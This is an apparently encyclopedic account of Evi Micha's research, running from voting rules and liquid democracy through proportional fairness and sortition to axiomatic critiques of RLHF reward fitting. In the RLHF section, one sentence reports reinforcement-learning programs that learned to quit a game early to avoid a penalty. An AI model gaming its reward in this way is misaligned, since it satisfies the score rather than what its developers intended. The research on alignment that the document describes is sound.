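# Evi Micha: career and research, from fair collective decisions to AI alignment

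## Patras, 2011 to 2018: first work on voting, and the ideas the later research uses

Evi Micha is a computer scientist who studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. She has been an assistant professor at the University of Southern California since August 2024. Part of her research concerns AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people want and value. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who train a language model on the judgments of people who disagree are in effect running a vote, and that the mathematics of voting can be used to find flaws in the rule they use.

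Micha first worked on voting at the University of Patras in Greece. Her curriculum vitae lists a diploma in computer engineering and informatics (2011 to 2016), with a thesis on the computational aspects of simple voting rules, and a master's degree (2016 to 2018), with a thesis on liquid democracy, a system in which people may hand their vote to someone else. Ioannis Caragiannis, then an associate professor at Patras and now at Aarhus University in Denmark, supervised both theses. Caragiannis works on algorithms, particularly for problems from economics. According to Caragiannis's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), each thesis led to a publication, and these were Micha's first two papers. She also worked in industry during these years, spending two summers as a software intern at the Greek company Mytilineos and six months as an analyst and developer at Cognity while starting the master's.

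### Voting rules and axioms

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. In the usual model, each voter ranks a set of alternatives from best to worst, and a rule maps these rankings to a winner or a collective ranking. Computational social choice is the part of computer science that designs and analyses such rules as algorithms. In the University of Toronto's 2023 *Graduation Spotlight*, Micha named voting systems, resource allocation and group decision-making among its uses.

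Different voting rules can give different results on the same ballots, so theorists need a way to compare them. They most often use axioms, which are properties that a fair or sensible rule should satisfy on every possible input. A rule fails an axiom if it violates the property on even one set of ballots. Kenneth Arrow made this approach famous in 1951 by proving that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can satisfy a short list of mild-looking axioms together.

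Two axioms matter most for Micha's later work, because Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) found in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the standard way of learning from human judgments violates both. Pareto optimality (PO) requires that if every voter ranks a above b, the collective ranking does too. Every standard voting method satisfies it.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) takes more explaining. For each pair of alternatives, ask which of the two more than half of the voters prefer. If one achievable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must output that ranking. (The word "achievable" does no work in an ordinary election, where any order can be the result. It matters for AI, where the mathematical form of the system rules some orders out.) There may be no such ranking, as these three voters show:

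| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c. But voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter is consistent. A majority will disagree with part of any ranking the rule returns, so PMC requires nothing here. If voter 3 swaps the last two places and ranks c, b, a, the cycle disappears. Then b beats both a and c by two votes to one, and c beats a by the same margin, so PMC requires the ranking b, c, a.

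Some respectable rules, such as the Borda count, fail this test. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. A majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, so PMC requires the ranking a, b, c. The Borda count gives b seven points, a six and c two, so it puts b first. Two of the five voters put a last and nobody puts b last, so someone who cares more about broad acceptability than about majorities may well prefer the Borda result. This makes PMC much easier to dispute than PO.

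### Two views of what a vote is

An older way of judging voting rules goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. It assumes that one answer is correct and treats votes as noisy signals of that ground truth. If nine doctors vote on whether a patient has pneumonia, for example, any doctor who votes for the wrong answer has made a mistake. The best rule is the one most likely to recover the correct answer. Statisticians call such a rule a maximum likelihood estimator, meaning that it picks the answer that would make the observed votes most probable.

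Suppose instead that nine flatmates vote on what colour to paint the kitchen. The losers wanted a different colour, but they weren't mistaken. There is no correct answer to check the voting rule against, so it has to be judged by whether it treats the voters reasonably, which is the question axioms address.

The ballots may look identical in the two cases, but the person counting them has different beliefs about why people disagree. Both papers from Micha's theses at Patras are based on the ground-truth view.

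### Recovering a true ranking from approvals

Caragiannis and Micha (2017), in *Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes*, asked how many voters it takes to find a true ranking when each voter gives only a list of favourites. They assume that a correct ranking of $m$ alternatives exists and that each voter forms a private, imperfect copy of it by a process known as the Mallows model. For each pair of alternatives the voter gets the order right with some probability $p$ of at least one half, and wrong otherwise. If the resulting judgments contain a circle, the voter throws them all away and starts again. This makes a ranking less likely the further it lies from the truth:

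$$\Pr[\sigma] \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

where $\sigma^*$ is the true ranking and $d$ counts the pairs on which the two rankings disagree. The voter then approves the top few alternatives in the private ranking, and the rule sorts all the alternatives by their number of approvals.

Caragiannis and Micha proved that if every voter approves the same number of alternatives, whatever that number is, the method needs at least $\tfrac14\varphi^{\,1-m/2}$ voters to recover the true ranking with probability of at least three quarters. This bound grows exponentially with the number of alternatives, $m$. With 50 alternatives and voters who judge each pair correctly with probability $p = 0.75$, it is about 70 billion voters.

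This is because a ballot helps to order two alternatives only if it approves one and leaves out the other. If every voter approves three alternatives out of fifty, almost nobody approves either of the two worst, so the ballots don't distinguish between them. The same problem arises with the two best if every voter approves 47, because almost everybody approves both. More accurate voters make this worse. Voters who never erred would all approve the same alternatives, so collecting more ballots would not help to order the alternatives they approved.

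The remedy is to ask each voter for a different number of approvals, drawn at random between 1 and $m-1$. Votes from people asked for one approval determine which alternative comes first, votes from people asked for two determine which comes second, and so on down the ranking. Caragiannis and Micha proved that the number of voters needed then grows only polynomially with $m$, even if some voters are much more reliable than others. In simulations with 50 alternatives, recovering the whole ranking 90% of the time took 2,250 voters at $p = 0.6$, 800 at $p = 0.75$, and 250 at $p = 0.95$. The proof's bounds are much higher, at about 120,000 voters for $p = 0.75$.

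All of these voters were simulated, and they behaved exactly as the Mallows model prescribes. The paper suggests crowdsourcing as an application, where workers may indeed be estimating something. It also gives the example of a local government that asks citizens to approve projects. The assumption that voters are estimating one true ranking, with some error, seems weaker there, because a person who wants a playground and a person who wants a car park may simply want different things.

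### The critique of liquid democracy

The master's thesis led to Caragiannis and Micha (2019), *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, published the year after Micha left Patras. Under liquid democracy, each citizen either votes on an issue or passes their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. Whoever finally votes casts their own vote and all those passed to them. Supporters expect the votes to end up with well-informed people. Caragiannis and Micha tested this in a model by Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia (Micha's later host at Harvard), in which one of two options is correct and each voter has a fixed chance of choosing it.

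One of their examples shows that delegating to someone less informed can make a group much more likely to choose correctly. Of 1,001 voters, 500 always choose wrongly, one is right 98% of the time, and the other 500, who all follow that one person, are each right 99% of the time. If everybody votes directly, the correct option wins only when all 501 voters outside the first group are right, which happens less than 1% of the time. If the 500 followers delegate their votes to the person they follow, the correct option wins 98% of the time.

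Caragiannis and Micha also showed that voters who decide whether to delegate by looking only at their own neighbours can do nearly 50 percentage points worse than the better of two crude alternatives, direct voting and giving every available vote to one person. Central coordination would not easily solve the problem, because finding even a nearly optimal pattern of delegation is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm can do it unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

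These are worst cases on networks built to produce them, and Caragiannis and Micha acknowledge that their conclusion might come from the modelling assumptions. They blame the combination of weighted majority voting and uncoordinated delegations. Gregory Butterworth and Richard Booth of Cardiff University later examined the argument in a reply, *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*.

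### How language models learn from human judgments

Micha's later work applies these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things out, receives a number for each result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. Somebody has to decide which results get high numbers, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can go badly wrong. Programs have learned, for instance, to quit a game early because quitting avoided a penalty. Choosing the numbers is even harder for a language model, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can recognise a good answer when they see one, and RLHF uses their judgements.

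Developers begin by collecting comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Each comparison goes into a dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response.

They then fit a reward function, which gives each response a number meant to say how desirable it is. In practice this is usually a second language model, altered so that it outputs a single score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, under which the chance that a person prefers response a to response b is

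$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

If a has reward 2 and b has reward 1, the formula gives $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same figure. To fit the reward function, the developers look for the rewards that make people's recorded choices most probable, which is maximum likelihood again. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer a to b, and nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit puts a about one point above b. The fitted function can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

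The last step is to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. A penalty holds it back from drifting too far from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the model's response, and KL is a standard measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the original model, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so a modest difference in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the original model gave a and b equally often, and the reward for a is one point higher. With $\beta = 5$, the trained model gives b less than 1% of the time, although 27 of the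 100 annotators preferred it.

Whether that is a good outcome depends on why the 27 chose b. Ge and colleagues point out that the usual justification for fitting BTL by maximum likelihood is the ground-truth view of voting, in which each response has a true quality and annotators perceive it with some error. Voters in the Mallows model err in much the same way, except that in BTL an error becomes less likely as the gap in quality grows. On this view, the 27 made a mistake that a good model should not repeat. Halpern and colleagues accept that the method has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree. They object that on the many prompts where people from different backgrounds want different things, a single reward function settles the conflict by a rule nobody chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, also warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The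 BTL model fits the same one-point gap for a prompt about the boiling point of ethanol, where the 27 are probably wrong, and for one about whether to leave a job to look after a parent, where they probably aren't.

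## Toronto, 2018 to 2023: doctoral research on fairness to groups

Micha started a PhD in computer science at the University of Toronto in September 2018 and finished it in August 2023. Her adviser was Nisarg Shah, who works on voting, fair division and the ethics of AI. Shah, a former doctoral student of Ariel Procaccia, had joined the university a year before her.

During the PhD, Micha became an affiliate of two Toronto institutes, the Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence (from March 2021) and the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society (from January 2022). She said in her interview with the University of Toronto that her fellowships there let her discuss fairness and ethics in AI with people from other disciplines. According to her curriculum vitae, she also made research visits to Procaccia at Harvard from September to December 2021 and to Haris Aziz at the University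 of New South Wales in Sydney from June to August 2022. She later published papers with both.

In her thesis, *Fair and Efficient Social Decision Making*, Micha (2023) set out to design decision-making algorithms that are provably fair and use limited resources well. The thesis won the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association's award for the best AI dissertation at a Canadian university in 2024, according to the University of Toronto's *CS alumna Evi Micha wins CAIAC 2024 Best Doctoral Dissertation Award*. Micha was also one of two runners-up for a prize for theses on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. The prize's official list, IFAAMAS's *Victor Lesser Distinguished Dissertation Award*, dates her award to 2023, the year of her thesis defence, but it was awarded in 2024. Shah had won the same prize for 2016 and Procaccia for 2008.

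### What a group can claim

Several chapters of the thesis use an idea from cooperative game theory called the core. An outcome is in the core if no group could take its fair share of the resources and use it to make every member better off. Suppose a town of 100 residents is building 10 facilities. Any 10 residents are a tenth of the town, so they are entitled to one facility. If all 10 would be closer to some other site than to any of the town's chosen sites, they have a justified complaint, and the town's choice is not in the core.

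The core protects every group that is large enough, including groups nobody has thought of, whereas most definitions of fairness in machine learning protect groups named in advance, for example by sex or race. However, a group has a claim under the core only if every member would gain from the same alternative. If nine of the ten residents would gain from the other site and the tenth would not, those ten have no claim.

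### Placing facilities

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to clustering, the task of choosing $k$ centres to serve $n$ points. *Proportionally Fair Clustering Revisited* (Micha and Shah, 2020) adapted an example from that paper. A city has 10,000 people, and ten villages far away have 100 people each. There is money for 11 parks. A standard method such as k-means, which tries to keep distances small overall, gives the city one park and each village one. But with 11,000 people and 11 parks, every 1,000 people are entitled to a park, so the city should get ten and the villages should share one.

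A perfectly fair choice may not exist. Micha and Shah show this with six people who live at the corners of two triangles that are far apart, each with sides of length 1. There are three facilities, so any two people are entitled to one, and the three people in one of the triangles must share a single facility. If it is in the middle of their triangle, it is 0.58 from each of them, and any two would rather have it halfway between them, at a distance of 0.5. Moving it there leaves the third person worse off, and that person can then form a new pair with one of the others. Some group always objects, as with the cyclic majorities among three voters.

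The definition therefore needs some slack. Under $\rho$-proportional fairness, a group of at least $n/k$ people has a valid complaint only if some site would be more than $\rho$ times closer for every member. Chen and colleagues devised an algorithm called greedy capture to find solutions that leave no group with a valid complaint. Circles grow at the same speed around every possible site. When a circle contains $n/k$ people, the algorithm opens a facility at its centre and removes those people. Circles around open facilities keep growing, and the algorithm removes anyone they reach. Chen and colleagues proved that the result always satisfies $\rho$-proportional fairness with $\rho = 1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, however one measures distance.

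Micha and Shah proved that the factor falls to 2 for ordinary straight-line distance, if facilities can go anywhere. Suppose that a group has a valid complaint after greedy capture finishes, so that every member is more than $\rho$ times closer to a site $y$ than to any open facility. Let $i$ be the first member the algorithm removed, and $x$ the facility whose circle reached $i$. The ancient Greek geometer Apollonius knew that the points at least $\rho$ times closer to $y$ than to $x$ fill a circle of radius $\frac{\rho}{\rho^2-1}d(x,y)$. The whole group lies inside that circle. If the distance from $i$ to $x$ were larger than this radius, the algorithm would have opened a facility for the group before it reached $i$. So $d(i,x)$ is at most the radius, and because a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

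$$d(x,y) \le d(i,x)+d(i,y) < \frac{\rho+1}{\rho}\,d(i,x) \le \frac{\rho+1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\rho^2-1}\,d(x,y) = \frac{d(x,y)}{\rho-1}.$$

This is possible only if $\rho$ is less than 2. The argument depends on the geometry of straight lines. For distances along a street grid, Micha and Shah found cases in which greedy capture does no better than 2.41.

They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a factor below 1.155 for straight-line distance (the two triangles show this) or below 1.4 on a grid. In a network without loops, such as a river system, a perfectly fair solution always exists. An algorithm can find it by working inward from the tips of the branches and opening a facility whenever the branch beyond a point contains $n/k$ people.

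A factor of 2 is a fairly weak guarantee for a neighbourhood, because ten residents who could all cut their walk from 19 minutes to 10 would have no complaint under it. The best possible factor for distances in general is still unknown. Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) recently raised the lower bound from 2 to 2.15 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, and the upper bound is still 2.41.

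### Choosing a citizens' assembly by lottery

Sortition means choosing a decision-making panel by lottery. Ancient Athens used it, and today it is mainly used to select citizens' assemblies, which discuss a public question and make recommendations. Supporters say it is fair, because everyone has a chance to serve, and representative, because a random panel resembles the population. An equal lottery for $k$ places among $n$ people is perfectly fair in the sense that everyone has the same chance, $k/n$, of being chosen. In *Is Sortition Both Representative and Fair?*, Ebadian, Kehne, Micha, Procaccia and Shah (2022) asked whether such a lottery is also representative.

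They assume a distance between any two people, which is small if one represents the other well. A person's distance from a panel is their distance to the $q$-th closest member. With $q=1$, people are content if one panel member is like them. With $q$ just above $k/2$, they want a majority of the panel to be like them, which makes sense if the panel votes. They then add up everyone's distances and compare the total for the best possible panel with the average total for the panels a lottery produces, in the worst case over all possible populations.

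If people want a majority, the equal lottery does reasonably well. Its average cost is at most $2k/(k-q+1)$ times the best possible, which is four times for a panel of 100 and $q=51$. This is because any two people's 51 closest panel members must include at least one member in common. If the two people are far apart, that member is far from at least one of them, so even the best panel has a high cost in a divided population, and a random one isn't much worse. The guarantee weakens as $q$ rises. At $q=90$, no method that gives everyone an equal chance can guarantee a cost within 4.5 times the best.

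If $q$ is at most half the panel, the equal lottery can be arbitrarily worse than the best panel. For example, with $q=1$, a panel of two might be drawn from 999 townspeople who all think alike and one islander who thinks very differently. A panel of the islander and any townsperson has a cost of zero, because everyone has a perfect representative, but an equal lottery picks the islander only once in 500 draws. Ebadian and colleagues proved that any method has this problem if it gives everyone a chance of serving somewhat higher than $q/n$. They also designed a compromise, RandomReplace, which starts with the best panel, draws $q$ people at random, and swaps each of them in for a panel member close to them. Everyone then has at least a $q/n$ chance of serving, and the average cost is at most $q+1$ times the best.

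The lottery did much better on real populations. Ebadian and colleagues used data on 30,162 people from a US census survey and 2,204 British respondents to the European Social Survey, and calculated distances between people from their characteristics, which they weighted at random. The best panel they could find usually had more than half the cost of a random one, even for small $q$. This is good evidence that the worst cases are unusual, but it does not show whether people with similar characteristics feel represented by each other. The researchers also drew panels from the whole population, whereas real assemblies draw on volunteers, who are often atypical.

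The islander example also casts doubt on total cost as a measure, because the panel that is best by that measure gives half its seats to a thousandth of the population, which is not proportional. Ebadian and Micha (2025) use the core instead in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, first circulated in 2024. They proved that an equal lottery approximately satisfies the core on average. They also adapted greedy capture into a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance and draws only panels that approximately satisfy the core. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, studied the panel's decisions, comparing how well the panel's favourite option and the population's favourite serve the whole population.

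### Reviewers for every research community

Large AI conferences receive papers from many research communities and use software to assign reviewers. Some communities get reviewers who know little about their subject, and some researchers have proposed breaking up the conferences. In *Group Fairness in Peer Review* (2024, with an earlier version at NeurIPS 2023), Aziz, Micha and Shah asked whether a better assignment of reviewers could remove communities' reason to leave a conference.

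In peer review, a group's fair share is the reviewing that its own members can do. An assignment of reviewers is in the core if no group of authors could set up a separate conference, review each other's papers there, and all get reviewers they prefer. At the separate conference, each paper must receive as many reviews as before, and nobody may exceed the normal workload or review their own paper.

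Perfect fairness may be impossible in clustering, but for peer review, Aziz and colleagues proved that an assignment in the core always exists, at least in their simplified model. Their algorithm, CoBRA, finds one quickly. Each author points to the reviewer they most want for a paper, among those who still have time. If author 1 points to 2, 2 points to 3, and 3 points to 1, the algorithm makes all three assignments and repeats the process. Suppose a group wants to leave. When the first member's papers had all their reviewers, everyone else in the group still had time to review, so the algorithm could have chosen any of them. It chose reviewers this author liked at least as much, so the author gains nothing by leaving.

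However, these trades can leave a paper without a reviewer. If three authors have one paper each and two of them review each other's papers, nobody is left to review the third author's paper. A second stage fixes this by rearranging some of the last assignments, and most of the mathematical difficulty is in proving that it always works without breaking the guarantee.

Aziz and colleagues compared CoBRA with two existing systems on data from the computer vision conference CVPR and the machine learning conference ICLR. The Toronto Paper Matching System (TPMS), which NeurIPS used for many years, maximises the total match between papers and reviewers. PR4A maximises the match for the paper with the worst match. The table shows results from 100 runs, each with a sample of 100 papers. The gain is the factor by which every member of some group could improve their reviewers' match scores by leaving.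 The gain is unlimited if every member's score was zero before leaving.

| Data | System | Runs in which a group would gain by leaving | Runs with unlimited gain | Average gain in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2017 | TPMS | 100% | 89% | 3.13 |
| CVPR 2017 | PR4A | 100% | 51% | 1.70 |
| CVPR 2018 | TPMS | 100% | 0% | 1.27 |
| CVPR 2018 | PR4A | 100% | 0% | 1.14 |
| ICLR 2018 | TPMS | 90% | 0% | 1.05 |
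| ICLR 2018 | PR4A | 100% | 0% | 1.09 |

Aziz and colleagues stress how often groups would gain by leaving, but the size of the gain matters too. Few researchers would start a new conference to get reviewers who match their papers 5% better. The 2017 figures are more worrying, although that dataset contains many match scores of zero. Under CoBRA, no group had a reason to leave, but the total match was 10% to 22% lower than under TPMS. The worst-served paper also fared much worse than under PR4A.

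The model assumes that every paper has a single author, which is rarely true in AI research. The CVPR data did not include authorship, so Aziz and colleagues simulated it by treating a well-matched reviewer as each paper's author. They do not consider the algorithm ready for use, and call for a compromise between stability and the overall quality of matches.

### Learning from several people's rewards

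Micha's closest doctoral paper to reinforcement learning is one from 2021 with Safwan Hossain and Shah. It concerns the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards which is best. In their version, each choice gives a different reward to each of several people, as when a website recommends the same item to everyone. The best option may differ from person to person, so the program learns how often to choose each one.

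Micha and her co-authors measured success by Nash welfare, the product of everyone's average rewards. Suppose three people share a radio, and two enjoy only jazz while the third enjoys only folk. Playing only jazz gives the highest total enjoyment, but it makes the product zero because the folk listener gets nothing. If jazz plays for a fraction $p$ of the time, the product is $p^2(1-p)$. This is highest at $p=2/3$, which gives the folk listener, who is a third of the audience, a third of the airtime.

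The program doesn't know these tastes at first, and it loses some welfare while it learns. Two simple methods, one that experiments at random and one that experiments in a separate first phase, have a total loss that grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, ignoring smaller factors. A version of UCB, a well-known method that uses what it has learned to choose its experiments, reduces this to $T^{1/2}$, and the team proved that no method can improve on that rate. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021. That December, Micha also sat on a panel at the conference's workshop on the political economy of reinforcement learning.

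### Pooled testing in Mexico

In November 2021, the staff of IPICYT, a research institute in Mexico, were in full lockdown because of COVID-19. They could enter for a few days only if they tested negative, and there weren't enough tests for everyone. The laboratory could mix up to five saliva samples in one test, and a negative result cleared everyone in the pool. If five people each have a 95% chance of being healthy, their pooled test is negative 77% of the time and clears 3.9 people on average, compared with 0.95 for an individual test.

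Micha, Procaccia and four colleagues studied who should share a pooled test when people differ in their risk of infection and in how much they need to be on site. An experimentalist, for example, needs the laboratory more than a theorist needs an office. Putting the same person in several pools can help, but it makes more work for the testing laboratory. The team proved that overlapping pools can never do more than four times as well as separate ones, and the largest advantage they found in any example was one sixth. They then designed a fast algorithm for separate pools. In computer experiments using data from a September 2022 pilot at IPICYT, its results were close to the best possible. Procaccia announced that a leading conference on economics and computation had named the paper its exemplary work in applied modelling for 2023.

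Unlike the work on the core, this study maximises total benefit without guaranteeing anything to any group. Someone with a high risk of infection and little need to be on site might never get a test.

### The aim after the doctorate

Micha had moved to Harvard by the time of the University of Toronto interview in November 2023. She said she was particularly interested in finding out which fairness notions from computational social choice could work well in other fields, such as machine learning. In 2024, she and Shah taught a tutorial on the subject, *Fairness in AI/ML via Social Choice*.

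## Harvard, 2023 to 2024: testing RLHF against the axioms of voting

In autumn 2023, Micha moved to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow with Ariel Procaccia, who had hosted her research visit two years earlier. Procaccia has been a professor at Harvard since 2020 and a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs since 2025.

Micha's work on AI alignment began with *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a project that ran from September 2023 to May 2024. Micha, Procaccia, Daniel Halpern and Itai Shapira worked on it at Harvard, and Luise Ge, Yevgeniy Vorobeychik and Junlin Wu at Washington University in St. Louis. They published it at NeurIPS 2024. Ge and colleagues list nine other papers connecting social choice with RLHF that came out while they were working on theirs. Three of these discussed judging RLHF by axioms but proved no results.

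In 2020, Procaccia had studied a similar question with Ritesh Noothigattu and Dominik Peters: which axioms hold when a program learns rewards from pairwise comparisons. They let each alternative have any reward, and found that the BTL model then satisfies PO but can fail PMC.

Halpern and colleagues explain that in that setting, if annotators compare every pair equally often, BTL's best-fitting rewards predict each response's average win rate exactly. Responses with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so BTL ranks responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, which is again the Borda count. If everyone prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other response, so BTL ranks a higher.

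A real reward model can't give every response its own independent reward, because it must also score responses that nobody has compared.

### Linear social choice

Ge and colleagues therefore describe each response by a list of numbers, its features, and make the reward a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\dots+\theta_dx_d.$$

Some reward models work like this. Their developers take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer, and train a single linear layer on top of what remains. Other developers also retrain the rest of the network, which the theoretical model doesn't cover. Each voter also has a set of weights, which nobody observes, and uses it to rank the responses. An aggregation rule takes only the rankings as input and produces one set of weights for everybody. Ge and colleagues call this linear social choice.

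The same weights score every response, so putting some responses in a certain order can fix the order of others. Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a later talk, gives an example with five responses:

$$A=(20,0,0),\quad B=(0,20,0),\quad C=(0,10,10),\quad D=(0,0,1),\quad E=(1,0,0).$$

Ranking A above B requires $20\theta_1>20\theta_2$, so the first weight must exceed the second. Ranking B above C requires $20\theta_2>10\theta_2+10\theta_3$, so the second must exceed the third. The first weight then exceeds the third, which puts E above D. No linear reward function can rank A above B above C and also D above E, even if most voters want both.

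A ranking is feasible if some set of weights produces it. PMC applies only when the majority's ranking is feasible, and sometimes it isn't. For example, if a response's features are an average of other responses' features, a linear function can never rank it first, because its score is the same average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them. A compromise that everybody ranks second may be such a response.

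### How BTL can overrule a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues proved that BTL no longer satisfies PO once rewards must be linear. Their construction starts with three responses, $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. Two thirds of the voters rank them a, b, c, and the other third rank them c, b, a. The construction then adds a near-copy of each response, $a'=(2-\varepsilon,1)$, $b'=(1-\varepsilon,1)$ and $c'=(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon/2)$, for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The majority ranks the six responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and the minority ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups agree on only one pair, both preferring c′ to c.

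The table shows rewards for $\varepsilon=0.1$, using weights that produce each group's ranking and the weights that BTL fits to all the votes.

| Response | Features | Majority, weights (1, 4) | Minority, weights (−1, 0) | BTL, weights about (0.42, 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
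| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BTL gives c a higher reward than c′. To see why, take a, b and c alone. By symmetry, the best fit puts b the same distance $t$ above c as it puts a above b. Response a wins two thirds of the votes against each of the others, so its two predicted win rates must add up to four thirds:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-2t}}=\frac43.$$

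The solution is $t\approx0.47$. The features of a and b differ only in the first number, so the first weight must be 0.47. The reward for b is the sum of the two weights and must also be 0.47, so the second weight is zero. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, adding the copies is almost the same as repeating each of these comparisons four times, so the best weights for all six responses approach (0.47, 0). With those weights, only the first feature counts, so c′, which has slightly less of it, gets a lower reward than c.

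The unanimous vote can't prevent this because it has very little influence on the fit. Fitting BTL by maximum likelihood means minimising a total penalty, to which each voter who prefers x to y contributes $\ln(1+e^{r(y)-r(x)})$. The features of c and c′ are so similar that getting their order wrong gives a penalty of about 0.71 per voter, barely more than the 0.69 for a tie. Getting it right while still favouring a over b would require the second weight to be more than twice the first, which would fit the other comparisons worse. Halpern and colleagues describe the general problem similarly. One set of weights has to serve every comparison, so pairs that are numerous or far apart dominate the fit.

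The example also violates PMC. Two thirds of the voters share a feasible ranking, and BTL returns a different one.

The published proof mistakenly gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would give c′ a negative reward and rank it below c. The weights (1, 4) in the table produce the stated ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof contains a wrong value and that the result holds once that value is corrected.

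Other standard ways of fitting rewards also fail PO and PMC. Ge and colleagues proved that this is true of every loss function that is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing, as long as the loss is lower at some point than it is at a tie. A loss is convex if its slope never falls as the error grows. The result covers the exponential and hinge losses as well as BTL. Developers like convex losses because they are easy to minimise.

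The theorem shows that RLHF isn't guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but not that serious violations are common. In the example, c′ loses by only 0.04 points. If the original language model gave c and c′ equally often, training with $\beta=5$ would make it give c about 1.2 times as often as c′. The voters' own reward functions in the table give the two nearly equal scores.

### A rule that satisfies both axioms

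One possible fix is to penalise the reward function only when it disagrees with a majority. Ge and colleagues proved that this restores pairwise majority consistency (PMC) but not Pareto optimality (PO), which fails under every rule based only on which of two responses the majority prefers.

Their proof uses five voters and nine responses, each with four features. One response, $c^*$, has all its features equal to 1/5. Each of the other eight has a single feature equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. A majority prefers $c^*$ to each of the others, but $c^*$ is an average of them, so any rule that ranks responses by a linear function must put at least one of them above it. Whichever response that is, the five voters could have produced the same majorities while all preferring $c^*$ to it. A rule that uses only majorities gives the same ranking in all these cases, so it will overrule a unanimous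 preference in at least one of them.

The team's own rule, leximax Copeland subject to PO, uses each response's Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by a majority. To fill first place, the rule takes the response with the highest score and checks whether any weights put it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If none do, it tries the response with the next highest score. Once first place is fixed, it fills second place in the same way and continues down the ranking. Each check is a small linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and computers can solve it quickly. The number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses.

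The rule can always return a ranking in this model, because each voter's own ranking is feasible and respects all the unanimous preferences. It satisfies PO by construction, and it satisfies PMC because ordering responses by Copeland score gives the majority's ranking whenever there is one. Ge and colleagues also proved that any response ranked first by more than half of the voters will come first, and that a winning response can't lose because a voter moves it up.

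The rule fails another axiom, separability, which says that if two groups separately get the same ranking, they should also get it when they vote together. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. Restricted to feasible rankings, it satisfies separability and PMC but fails PO. If it is modified to satisfy PO, it fails separability.

In the example with six responses, leximax Copeland returns the majority's ranking exactly, and it would do so even if the majority were only 51%. These axioms concern only the order of the rewards, but the last step of RLHF also depends on their size. BTL at least gives responses nearly equal rewards when the voters are nearly evenly split. If a rule guarantees only an order, the developer has to decide how far apart to set the rewards.

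Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods. They also assume that every voter ranks all the responses, whereas real annotators compare only a few pairs. This assumption strengthens the negative results, since BTL fails even with complete information, but it makes the new rule harder to use. They point out that the rule needs only the majority and unanimous preferences, which developers could estimate from a sample. That seems reasonable for majorities, but unanimity is harder to estimate because a sample can never rule out a single dissenter.

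Micha, Soroush Ebadian and Halpern also wrote *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (2024), about voting with a limited number of comparisons. Metric distortion measures how much worse a voting rule's choice can be than the best option when people prefer options closer to them.

### Larger models, better data and written principles

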